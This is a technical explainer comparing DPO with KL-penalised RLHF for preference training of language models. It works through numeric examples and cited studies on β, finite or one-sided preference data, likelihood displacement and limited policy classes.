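The practical concern behind the theorem is sound. At β = 2, successful DPO training raises the probability of C from 10% to 20% and lowers that of A from 60% to 44%. The loss falls and the implicit rewards rank all three responses correctly, but the model still produces A most often. RLHF with the same β and reference policy gives the same result, because C overtakes A only when β is below 1.12.

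Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1 and found that their condition failed for 45.5% of the preference pairs they examined. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the reward term (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β averaged only 0.20.

The reward term looks too small because it implies an average reward gap of 0.02, at which a Bradley-Terry rater would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. The scores are probably not in log-odds units, so the 45.5% failure rate is probably too high. But a gap of 2 would add only 20 nats to the log-odds at β = 0.1, and about 30% of pairs would still fail if the reference log-odds are roughly normally distributed.

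Much of the spread probably comes from length, since a long response has a low total probability however good it is. The 30% figure doesn't mean that the model behaves badly on 30% of prompts. The ranking of two particular texts is also less informative about a real model than the ranking of A and C is in the example, where the model can produce only three responses.

They also tested DPO with deliberately bad reference policies. They trained the model to imitate the rejected responses in 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. CPO subtracts a margin from the gap in implicit rewards inside the loss, so the policy has to favour the preferred response more strongly.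 The bad references lowered CPO's win rate too, since it reached 34.0% with an uncorrupted reference and the same judge.

These results suggest that a different target can be better when the reference policy is poor. They don't show that DPO missed the RLHF optimum, since nobody trained an RLHF model from the corrupted references. Another experiment casts some doubt on the explanation. It modified DPO to treat the reference log-odds as zero whenever the reference policy favoured the rejected response. This repairs the ranking directly, but the win rate was only 23.9%, ten points below CPO's. Most of CPO's advantage over this baseline must therefore come from something other than ruling out negative reference log-odds.

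### β sets both the distance and the speed

In RLHF, β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. In DPO it has a second effect, on the size of the training steps. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of y against y′ above their reference value. At the optimum,

m = (r(y) − r(y′))/β.

For C against A, the target shift is 2 nats at β = 1 and 20 nats at β = 0.1. The gradient of the average loss on the pair with respect to m is β·(q − p), where q = σ(βm). Training starts at the reference policy, where m = 0 and q = ½, so the initial gradient has size β·|p − ½|. Lowering β therefore moves the target further away and makes the initial gradient smaller.

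If the model has a separate score for each response and training uses plain gradient descent with small steps, the number of steps needed to cover a given fraction of the distance is proportional to 1/β². The table below applies this to the running example, with the loss computed on the same mix of pairs as before.

| β | Target shift, C against A | Initial gradient | Steps relative to β = 1 | KL from π_ref at optimum | Loss at optimum |
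| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 nat | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.534 |
| 1 | 2 nats | 0.38 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.534 |
| 0.5 | 4 nats | 0.19 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.534 |
| 0.1 | 20 nats | 0.04 | 100 | 2.30 | 0.534 |

Kruzhilov demonstrated the effect by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset with plain stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Over a twentyfold range of β, the size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. The final KL from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, as expected, since a smaller β means a weaker penalty. But at the smallest value, β = 0.0005, the model hardly moved, even though its target policy was the furthest from the reference model.

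Kruzhilov explains this pattern by assuming that training on a pair effectively ends when the gradient falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and limited training time. If the same response always wins, the policy doesn't move when β is below 2τ, and it moves furthest when β is about 4.6τ. Applying the rule to C and A with their true win rate of 88.1% gives similar values, 2.6τ and 5.6τ.

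In the HelpSteer3 runs, the largest movement occurred near β = 0.0028, which puts the tolerance τ at about 0.0006. Another learning rate or a longer run would change τ, so 0.0028 is not a generally good setting for β. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradients, which partly hides the weakening of training at very small β, although Kruzhilov still found it under AdamW.

These results conflict with Su and colleagues' conclusion that lowering β (raising τ in their notation, where τ = 1/β) makes DPO converge faster. Their theorem bounds the size of the gradient, which is small even at the start of training when β is small. At β = 0.001, the initial gradient for C and A is about 0.0004, although the policy is still 2,000 nats short of its target log-odds. A small gradient therefore doesn't show that training has converged.

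The loss is a poor guide for a similar reason. It depends on β and m only through their product, so its minimum in the table is 0.534 at every β, while the KL from the reference policy ranges from 0.07 to 2.30. Kruzhilov reports real runs with nearly identical loss curves but a several-fold difference in KL. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the run with the lowest loss may be selecting the one that trained fastest.

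Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that has the same minimiser as DPO's for any positive β, and doesn't claim that β's second role changes DPO's optimum. The rescaling removes the direct link between β and the size of the updates, so developers can choose the target and the learning rate separately. As β goes to zero, the loss becomes linear in m, so its gradient with respect to m is the same size for every label, however large the margin already is.

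Standard DPO weights each label by σ(−βm), where m is the shift in favour of the response that won, so the weight shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. The linear limit has the same weakness in principle, because any pair in which one response usually wins keeps pushing the policy away from the reference without ever reaching an optimum. Kruzhilov therefore treats the linear limit as a less regularised special case and doesn't recommend it as a default.

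## Where does DPO go when the data are finite or incomplete?

Real datasets rarely meet the conditions under which DPO and RLHF share an optimum. These datasets often have one label per pair and contain almost none of the responses the model could write. The DPO loss may then have no minimum, or many, and changing β fixes neither problem.

### When the same response always wins

Suppose raters compare C with A ten times and C wins every time. As before, let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of C against A. The loss per label is log(1 + exp(−βm)). At β = 1, this is 0.127 for m = 2, 0.0067 for m = 5 and 0.00005 for m = 10. A larger m always gives a lower loss, so training keeps pushing A's probability towards zero.

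*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that this happens at every β. A higher β only means that a smaller margin gives the same loss.

If A wins even once, the fitted gap in implicit reward is finite. If C wins nine of ten comparisons, the gap is log 9, or about 2.20, close to the true gap of 2.

| Wins for C out of ten | Chance | Fitted reward gap | Odds of C against A at β = 1 |
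| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 28% | infinite | infinite |
| 9 | 38% | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 23% | 1.39 | 0.67 |
| 7 or fewer | 11% | at most 0.85 | at most 0.39 |

The odds under π* are 1.23.

Ten labels per pair is a lot. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect only one label per pair, or a few at most, in many practical situations. With one label for each of the three pairs in the running example, there is a 64% chance that C wins both its comparisons, a 20% chance that B does and a 3% chance that A does. In each case, DPO moves toward a policy that always gives the winning response. In the remaining 13% of cases, the labels form a cycle, so the best fit scores all three responses equally and DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. These outcomes don't depend on β, and none is close to the target at β = 1.

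Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the case without a cycle, using a policy with one adjustable score for each of three responses. At every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always gives the top response. DPO also drives the probability of any response that has never won towards zero, a related failure that they consider more common in real data. If every response in a dataset appears in only one comparison, half of the responses have never won.

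### Does a separate reward model help?

RLHF first fits a reward model with the same loss, so if that model could score each response independently, its scores would diverge too. PPO's target would then exclude A at every β, just as DPO's does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimum whenever a best-fitting reward exists, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

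"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that RLHF is more robust than DPO in practice because its reward model underfits. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still hold the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. But the benefit comes from the regularisation, which a developer could also add to DPO as a penalty on large implicit rewards.

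Finite scores also do less to prevent the target from excluding A when β is low. If a reward model's scores stay between −2 and 2, the target odds of C against A are at most about 9 to 1 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, they can reach about 4 × 10^16 to 1, which in practice excludes A anyway.

### Responses that nobody compared

Now suppose raters supply unlimited labels, but only on A and C. At β = 1, minimizing the loss fixes the odds of C against A at 1.23 to 1. B doesn't appear in the loss, so its probability can be anything. All four policies below have the lowest possible DPO loss, 0.365.

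| A | B | C | J with the true rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.292 |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.754 |
| 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.768 |
| 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.006 | −0.143 |

The reference policy has a J of 0.5, so the first and last policies are worse than no training at all.

Fisch and colleagues consider data with both missing comparisons and one-sided labels. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair, that each pair has one label, and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then minimises the DPO loss whenever every losing response has a probability approaching zero and every winning response has a positive probability. For example, if C beat A in the only labelled pair, a policy that answers B 99.99% of the time and C 0.01% of the time minimises the loss. They note that β can slow the approach to such a solution but can't change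 which policies minimise the loss.

These results describe which policies minimise the loss, but training may not reach the worst of them. If each response has its own score, each gradient step on an A–C pair changes the scores of A and C by equal and opposite amounts and does not change B's score. If training starts from the reference policy and has unlimited A–C labels, it ends exactly at π*.

But this is luck, because B's true reward happens to lie midway between the other two. If B's reward were −5, the data and the trained policy would not change. The policy would still give B 38%, while π* would give it only 0.15%.

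### Can PPO reach the same bad policies?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO allows bad solutions that PPO doesn't. They prove that any policy PPO can reach, with a reward model fitted to the same data, also minimises the DPO loss, because the policy's implicit reward equals the fitted reward up to a constant.

To show that the reverse is false, they use a reference policy that gives two responses equal probability and never gives a third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A policy with probabilities (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss, but PPO can't reach it because the third response has zero reference probability.

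The counterexample depends on the reference probability being exactly zero. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implicit reward is undefined in that case, but exact zeros are rare in language models. If the reference probability is positive, PPO can also reach the bad policy. In the running example, a reward model that scores A, B and C at 0, 6.09 and 2 fits the A–C labels perfectly, and PPO's target at β = 1 then answers B 99% of the time.

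So the practical difference must come from how reward models score unfamiliar responses and from how each method trains. PPO samples from the policy it is training, so the KL penalty applies to whatever that policy produces, including responses no rater has seen. DPO computes its log-ratios only on responses in the dataset.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this using small neural networks, eight prompts, eight possible responses, and preference data that cover only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some uncovered responses too high a reward, but PPO kept their probabilities low. The experiment shows that the failure can occur, but gives little evidence of how often it occurs in language models.

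### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample that doesn't need one-sided labels or a large error on the responses the reference policy produces. Suppose the reference policy produces only two responses, and DPO's fitted rewards for both are too low by a small amount e. The learned policy's probability for each is then the target probability times exp(−e/β), and the remaining 1 − exp(−e/β) goes to a third response. With e = 0.1, that remainder is 10% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1.

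Because the third response has zero reference probability, the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity. With a small positive reference probability, the KL penalty would be finite but still large. If the reference probability were 10^−10, giving the response 63% probability would add about 14 nats to the KL divergence, a penalty of 1.4 units of reward at β = 0.1.

Their positive result for DPO requires global coverage: no policy can make any response more than some constant C_glo times as likely as the reference policy does. The shortfall in J is then at most proportional to C_glo times the root-mean-square error of the fitted rewards. In the running example C_glo is 10, set by C, the response with the lowest reference probability. For 24-token continuations of GPT-2 it is at least 10^113, the number of possible continuations, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

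For RLHF, a bound of the same form needs only local coverage, where the constant applies to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, training can raise the average reward by at most 2R. The reference policy has no KL penalty, and the optimal policy must score at least as well after its own penalty is subtracted, so its KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β.

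The bounded reward is essential, and Song and colleagues concede that RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model could output arbitrarily large scores. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. That seems fair, but the limit on the KL divergence is loose when β is low. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. A policy within that limit can give one text a probability of 10% even if that is e^200 times the text's probability under the reference policy.

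Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence still allows enormous ratios, and they assume that the local constant is reasonably small. Their theorem therefore shows that RLHF's bound is never worse than DPO's, but it does not show that RLHF's bound is good for a real model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, cites work that replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty to obtain stronger guarantees.

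### The benchmark comparisons

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on dialogue and programming. Iterated DPO collects new pairs from the model between rounds of training.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
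| APPS, introductory programming problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition programming problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO has the best result on every test except SafeRLHF, where it nearly matches iterated DPO on safety and scores much higher on helpfulness.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues on SafeRLHF is directly relevant to coverage. DPO produced only 55.4% safe responses when it started from a model trained on a different dataset, and 71.8% when that model was first trained on the safe responses in SafeRLHF. PPO produced over 99% safe responses from either starting point.

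The other gaps have several possible causes. PPO needed careful tuning. With a small batch and no normalisation of advantages, it solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the model's score before training. The best PPO version on APPS also updated the reference model gradually during training, which weakens the KL penalty and changes the target. In the programming tasks, PPO's reward came from running test cases, while DPO was trained only on pairs of programs.

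The helpfulness comparison on SafeRLHF is also unfair to DPO. The DPO scores in the main comparison match those from a run trained without the pairs in which both responses were safe, which Xu and colleagues labelled by helpfulness. A run that kept those pairs scored 2.46 for helpfulness, compared with −2.86 without them and 1.69 for PPO in the main comparison, but it was less safe, at 80.8%.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

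The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, if the log-probability of the rejected response falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

Displacement can occur even when DPO training reaches its target, π*, exactly. With the running example's usual mix of pairs, the average log-probability of the preferred response falls from −1.37 under the reference policy to −8.35 under π* at β = 0.1. It falls because A and B each win some comparisons, but π* almost never produces them.

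Razin and colleagues found cases that this can't explain. They trained models on the preferred word with supervised learning, then with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" gained.

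In a language model, a word's score is the inner product of the word's vector with a hidden state that all words share. A gradient step that trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the score of every word whose vector points that way. "No" can therefore become less likely if other words gain more. If each word's score could be adjusted independently, every step would make the preferred word more likely.

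Suppose, for example, that each vector is a single number, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. "No" minus "Never" is 0.5, so a step of size one raises the hidden state by 0.5. The score of "Yes" then rises by 0.5, while "No" falls by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. The step widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which lowers the loss, but it also raises the score of "Yes" relative to both.

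Fisch and colleagues prove a similar result for a model that ignores word order. Suppose its vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "answer", all equally likely at first, and it is trained to prefer "good answer" to "bad answer". Training raises the score of "good", lowers the score of "bad" and leaves the score of "answer" unchanged. When the scores reach 3, −3 and 0, the model writes "good good" 90% of the time, and the probability of "good answer" has fallen from 11% to 4.5%.

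Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used preference training to try to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

This parameter sharing can also help. Song and colleagues prove that, in a model whose scores are linear in features of the response, DPO can raise the probability of the best response even if it never appears in the data, without raising the probability of any response that does. Whether displacement is harmful depends on which responses gain probability, so a falling log-probability during training does not by itself show a problem.

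### Which remedies work?

**Early stopping** keeps the margins finite, but the result then depends on the learning rate and the length of the run as well as on β. Fisch and colleagues add that the winner's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar, so a stopping time early enough for those pairs may be too early for pairs that differ more.

**A supervised term** rewards the model for giving the preferred responses a high probability, which counters displacement directly. But it also penalizes responses for being absent from the data. When only A and C have labels, even a tiny supervised term selects the policy that never answers B, which has a J of 0.292.

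In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs whose two responses had similar hidden states in the model prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a supervised term.

**A KL penalty** added to the DPO loss makes better use of the reference policy. In the A–C example, a tiny penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) keeps B at its reference probability of 30%. A tiny penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) gives B 40%, as if its reward were 1.10, the policy's average reward on A and C. Both resulting policies have a J close to the best possible, but neither penalty uses information about how good B is. A large penalty would also pull the policy away from π* when the data are complete.

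Song and colleagues tested the second kind of penalty, which needs fresh samples from the policy but no labels for them. With their method, HyPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% on summaries, compared with 44.4% under DPO, and a KL divergence of 49 nats rather than 69. HyPO still performed worse than PPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that adding a KL penalty preserved mathematics and common-sense reasoning scores that fell under ordinary DPO.

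**Reward distillation** brings back the separate reward model. Fisch and colleagues use a squared-error loss to train the policy so that the difference in implicit reward between two responses matches the difference in the reward model's scores. If the score difference is finite, so is the target, even if one response won every comparison. The reward model can also score unlabeled pairs, which extends coverage, but its scores for unfamiliar responses may be wrong.

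They tested this on summaries by selecting training data in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80% of the time. When it was preferred half the time or less, distillation beat both DPO and IPO, a variant designed to keep margins finite. Distilling from five reward models generally worked best there. The researchers had deliberately given those five models different length biases, so they had the advantage of knowing which bias to expect. On ordinary helpfulness data, the gain was small. The five-model version beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

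Sampling new responses from the current policy is the most direct way to address missing coverage, because a response that gains too much probability will appear in later comparisons. Correction can still be slow. If the policy answers B 99% of the time, only about 2% of sampled pairs will contain two different answers to compare.

On SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues sampled new responses, labelled them with a learned reward model and repeated DPO. The share of safe responses was 71.8% for DPO on the fixed data, 86.7% after one round of the new procedure and 99.7% after two. Better coverage may not explain all of the improvement, because each round also used the latest policy as its reference, which has much the same effect as lowering β.

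On APPS, iterated DPO scored below the starting model at all three model sizes, even though the labels came from running test cases. This may be because some training pairs still contained programs the model would rarely write itself. When none of the model's five attempts at a problem worked, Xu and colleagues used a correct program from the dataset as the winner.

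## What happens when the model cannot represent the target?

When a model cannot represent π*, KL-penalised reinforcement learning and DPO generally have different optima, even with unlimited data and error-free labels. By the gap identity, reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*) over the policies the model can represent. DPO instead fits the policy's implied preference probabilities to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it.

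Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO geometrically. If a policy has d parameters, its possible implicit rewards form a d-dimensional surface in the much larger space of all reward functions. DPO projects the true reward onto that surface, measuring distance by the count-weighted sum of KL(p‖q) over pairs. If the true reward lies off the surface, the counts determine which point on it DPO reaches.

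### Unlimited clean data can make a policy worse

Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Subtracting one from each reward gives the running example's rewards for B, C and A, in that order. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it is uniform, unlike the running example's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

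Raising θ makes B more likely and C less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. The target requires both B and C to be more likely than A, and no value of θ achieves this.

The policy's implicit reward for B is βθ higher than A's, and its implicit reward for C is βθ lower than A's. Fitting only the labels on A and B gives βθ = 1, fitting only those on B and C gives −0.5, and fitting only those on A and C gives −2. DPO has to fit all three pairs with one value of θ, so the result is a compromise. The table shows it at β = 1.

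| Policy | θ | A | B | C | Average reward | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A–B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs B–C | −0.5 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.507 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A–C | −2 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.314 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
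| KL-penalised reinforcement learning | −1.00 | 0.245 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| π*, outside the family | none | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

The second row is Gopalan and colleagues' failure case. DPO correctly learns that B beats A 73% of the time, but the resulting policy implies that B beats C 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. The probability of C, the best response, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy.

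If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves the policy the wrong way once A–B pairs make up more than about 65% of the comparisons. All three pairs would be equally common if they were drawn independently from the uniform reference policy, and DPO would then improve the policy. But preference data often come from a different model, which can make the counts uneven. With the 67%, 22% and 11% mix from the earlier sections, DPO moves the policy slightly the wrong way and the average reward falls to 0.98.

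Gopalan and colleagues state their result for sufficiently large β. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy, where the surface of implicit rewards is nearly flat, so they can treat it as a plane. Their example doesn't need this assumption because its implicit reward gaps are exactly proportional to θ. At β = 0.1, labels on A and B alone would give θ = 10, and the policy would almost always answer B. The surface is curved for neural networks, so the general analysis depends on a large β.

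Reinforcement learning with the true reward can't lower the average reward in this way, because the best policy in a restricted family must at least match the reference policy's J, even with the KL penalty subtracted.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that a restricted policy can't respond to every feature of the reward. Near the reference policy, the reinforcement learning optimum depends on the reward only through

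Σ π_ref(y)·r(y)·∇log π_ref(y),

which has one component per parameter. Many reward functions share the same value of this sum and therefore lead to the same policy. AuxDPO adds an adjustable number δ(y) to each response's implicit reward and requires the δ values to leave the sum unchanged. These numbers can then account for the part of people's preferences that the policy can't act on.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for B, −1 for C and 0 for A, so δ must be the same for B and C. If δ is 1.5 higher for B and C than for A, then βθ = −0.5 fits all three pairs exactly. The counts no longer matter, as long as the comparisons link all three responses. With only A–B labels, any θ would fit the data with some choice of δ.

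At β = 1, AuxDPO's solution is θ = −0.5, halfway to the reinforcement learning optimum of −1.00. Its J is still close to the optimum's, at 1.12 compared with 1.15. At β = 10, the two values of θ differ by about 5%. The theorem guarantees agreement only for large β, but Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for β.

The practical version also departs from the theory. It has a separate δ for each response in the dataset and enforces the constraint with a penalty. Language models usually have far more parameters than there are training pairs, so the gradients of different responses are likely to be linearly independent. If they are, only δ = 0 meets the constraint exactly, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. Any benefit over DPO then depends on the penalty being loose enough to allow nonzero δ.

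The benchmark gains are nevertheless large. Gopalan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before preference training. Training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gap was smaller after training on MMLU-Pro's own questions, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. AuxDPO also beat DPO at ranking good answers above bad ones in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. These comparisons include no RLHF-trained model, so they don't show whether AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF optimum.

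### Which model is too limited?

Shi and colleagues compare DPO with both stages of RLHF, reward modelling and policy optimisation, because the reward model may be limited as well as the policy. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and score each final policy by J, computed with the true reward.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent π*? | Which method has the higher J? |
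| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Either |

When the policy class is limited but the reward model is not, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy, so DPO can't do better than RLHF. Shi and colleagues show that it can do worse. Their example has two good responses, X and Y, with the same reward, and a bad response, W, with reward 0. As before, the reference policy is uniform and the policy has one parameter, θ, with the probabilities of X, Y and W proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1.

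Comparisons of X with W push θ up, while comparisons of Y with W push it down by the same amount. X and Y tie, which also favours θ = 0. If each pair is compared equally often, DPO therefore stays at the uniform policy for every β and reward size, and a third of its answers are bad.

Reinforcement learning can do better because moving θ in either direction makes W less likely. With a reward of 1 for X and Y, and β = 0.1, it has two equally good optima, one giving 99.995% probability to X and the other giving the same to Y. At either optimum, J is 0.890, compared with 0.667 for DPO. If β is at least a third of the reward, reinforcement learning also stays at the uniform policy and loses this advantage.

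Sampling new pairs during training doesn't necessarily help DPO. Shi and colleagues consider a version with a reward of 12, β = 1 and θ limited to between −2 and 2. They prove that online DPO also ends at the uniform policy there, even with a sampler designed to make its gradient resemble that of reinforcement learning. The uniform policy has a J of 8, lower than the 9.9 at θ = 2.

Shi and colleagues reverse the example to show a case that favours DPO. Here the policy can represent any distribution, but the reward model must score W exactly midway between X and Y. The best fit gives all three the same score, so RLHF leaves the uniform policy unchanged. DPO has no such restriction and reaches π*, with a J of 0.959 at β = 0.1.

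If the reward model and the policy model are limited in the same way, so that the reward model can represent the policy model's implicit rewards and no others, RLHF and DPO fit the same reward and end at the same policy. Online DPO can do better than both because it trains on pairs sampled from the policy it is improving. If one model is more flexible than the other, either RLHF or DPO can produce the better policy.

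These results show that a gap can exist, but not that it is large. In one construction with a more flexible reward model, the learned reward is twice the true one, and RLHF moves the policy further than it should. DPO achieves a higher J, but only by about five millionths.

Shi and colleagues also ran small experiments with GPT-2-Large, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak or when both were. In the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF used the true reward, which developers never have when they work with human preferences.

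They cite Rafailov and colleagues' experiments as further evidence that DPO can outperform PPO when the reward model is weak. A weak reward model can't fully explain those results, because in the film-review test DPO also outperformed PPO when PPO used the true reward.

### When a small β leads to one answer

In the example with X, Y and W, reinforcement learning achieves a higher J by dropping one of two equally good answers. The target at β = 0.1 gives X and Y almost 50% each, but the best policy in the family gives nearly all the probability to one of them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this is likely to happen more widely when the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one.

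As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference policy conditioned on validity, which Dymetman calls the "filtered model". Matching it may require a language model to coordinate its choices across many tokens, which is much harder than memorising one valid answer. Dymetman cites earlier work showing that, for some simple validity checks, no standard autoregressive model can match the filtered model.

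A small β favours the easy solution because validity then outweighs the KL penalty. Of two policies, the more valid one has the higher J if its lead in validity exceeds β times its extra KL from the reference policy. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs. One policy is 93% valid and close to the filtered model, with a total variation distance of 0.07 (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). The other is 98% valid but at a distance of 0.54, because it puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second policy has the higher J when β is below about 0.064.

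He also trained a small language model that produces three-token outputs from a vocabulary of three tokens, so there are 27 possible outputs. An output is valid if its first and last tokens match, as in nine of the 27. The base model produces valid outputs 35% of the time. The trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered model.

At β = 0.2, the trained policy gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the first token. The filtered model gives about 49% to the other six valid outputs. At β = 0.1, the trained policy gave 97% to 000 alone.

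Some of this concentration is unavoidable. A fully valid policy of this kind must always follow a given middle token with the same last token, so it can produce at most three different outputs. But the objective does not favour reducing three outputs to one. A policy that produces 000, 111 and 222 in their base-model proportions has a smaller KL from the base model than one that always produces 000. Both can be essentially 100% valid, so the more varied policy has the higher J at every β.

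The final collapse must therefore come from the optimiser, which was gradient ascent from the base model. Dymetman found a similar failure when the trained model could represent the filtered model. Starting from the solution for a larger β substantially reduced that failure. He attributes it to optimisation, and describes his broader claim about small β as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee. The experiment supports the prediction that a limited model loses valid answers, but the model lost more of them than the objective alone would cause it to lose.

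### Which divergence should the fit minimise?

The nearest policy depends on the direction of the KL divergence. In the example with X, Y and W, minimising KL(π*‖π) selects the uniform policy, because this direction heavily penalises making either X or Y rare, and a policy in the family can keep both common only by keeping W common too. Minimising KL(π‖π*) heavily penalises giving W much probability, so it selects a policy that almost always answers X or one that almost always answers Y.

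Dymetman takes the filtered model as the target π* and favours minimising KL(π*‖π), where π is the policy, or a divergence between KL(π*‖π) and KL(π‖π*). KL(π‖π*) itself is unusable for ordinary language models because it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an invalid answer. He cites experiments in which moving towards KL(π*‖π) gave more diverse answers. In his own three-token experiment, however, the policy that minimises KL(π*‖π) gives valid answers only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model's 35%.

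In contrast, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that a policy that cannot fully represent π* should capture its main peaks, because a policy that tries to cover every peak may also give high probability to poor responses between them. This argument is reasonable when the user sees one response. It is weaker when the user can draw many responses and check them, since a missing correct answer then matters more and a bad one matters less.

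Efficient exact optimisation (EXO) minimises KL(π‖π*) without reinforcement learning. It draws several responses to a prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and forms two distributions over them: a reward distribution proportional to exp(r/β) and a policy distribution proportional, in the simplest form, to π/π_ref. EXO then reduces the KL divergence from the policy distribution to the reward distribution. If the sample contains A, B and C once each at β = 1, the reward distribution gives them 9%, 24% and 67%, and the policy distribution starts at a third each.

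Ji and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, EXO improves the policy in the same direction as reinforcement learning, whatever form the policy takes. Small samples may be a problem when π* is far from the model they are drawn from. In the running example at β = 0.1, π* almost always answers C, but four responses sampled from the reference policy have a 66% chance of not including C. Ji and colleagues nevertheless report that EXO outperformed DPO and PPO on summarisation, dialogue and instruction following.

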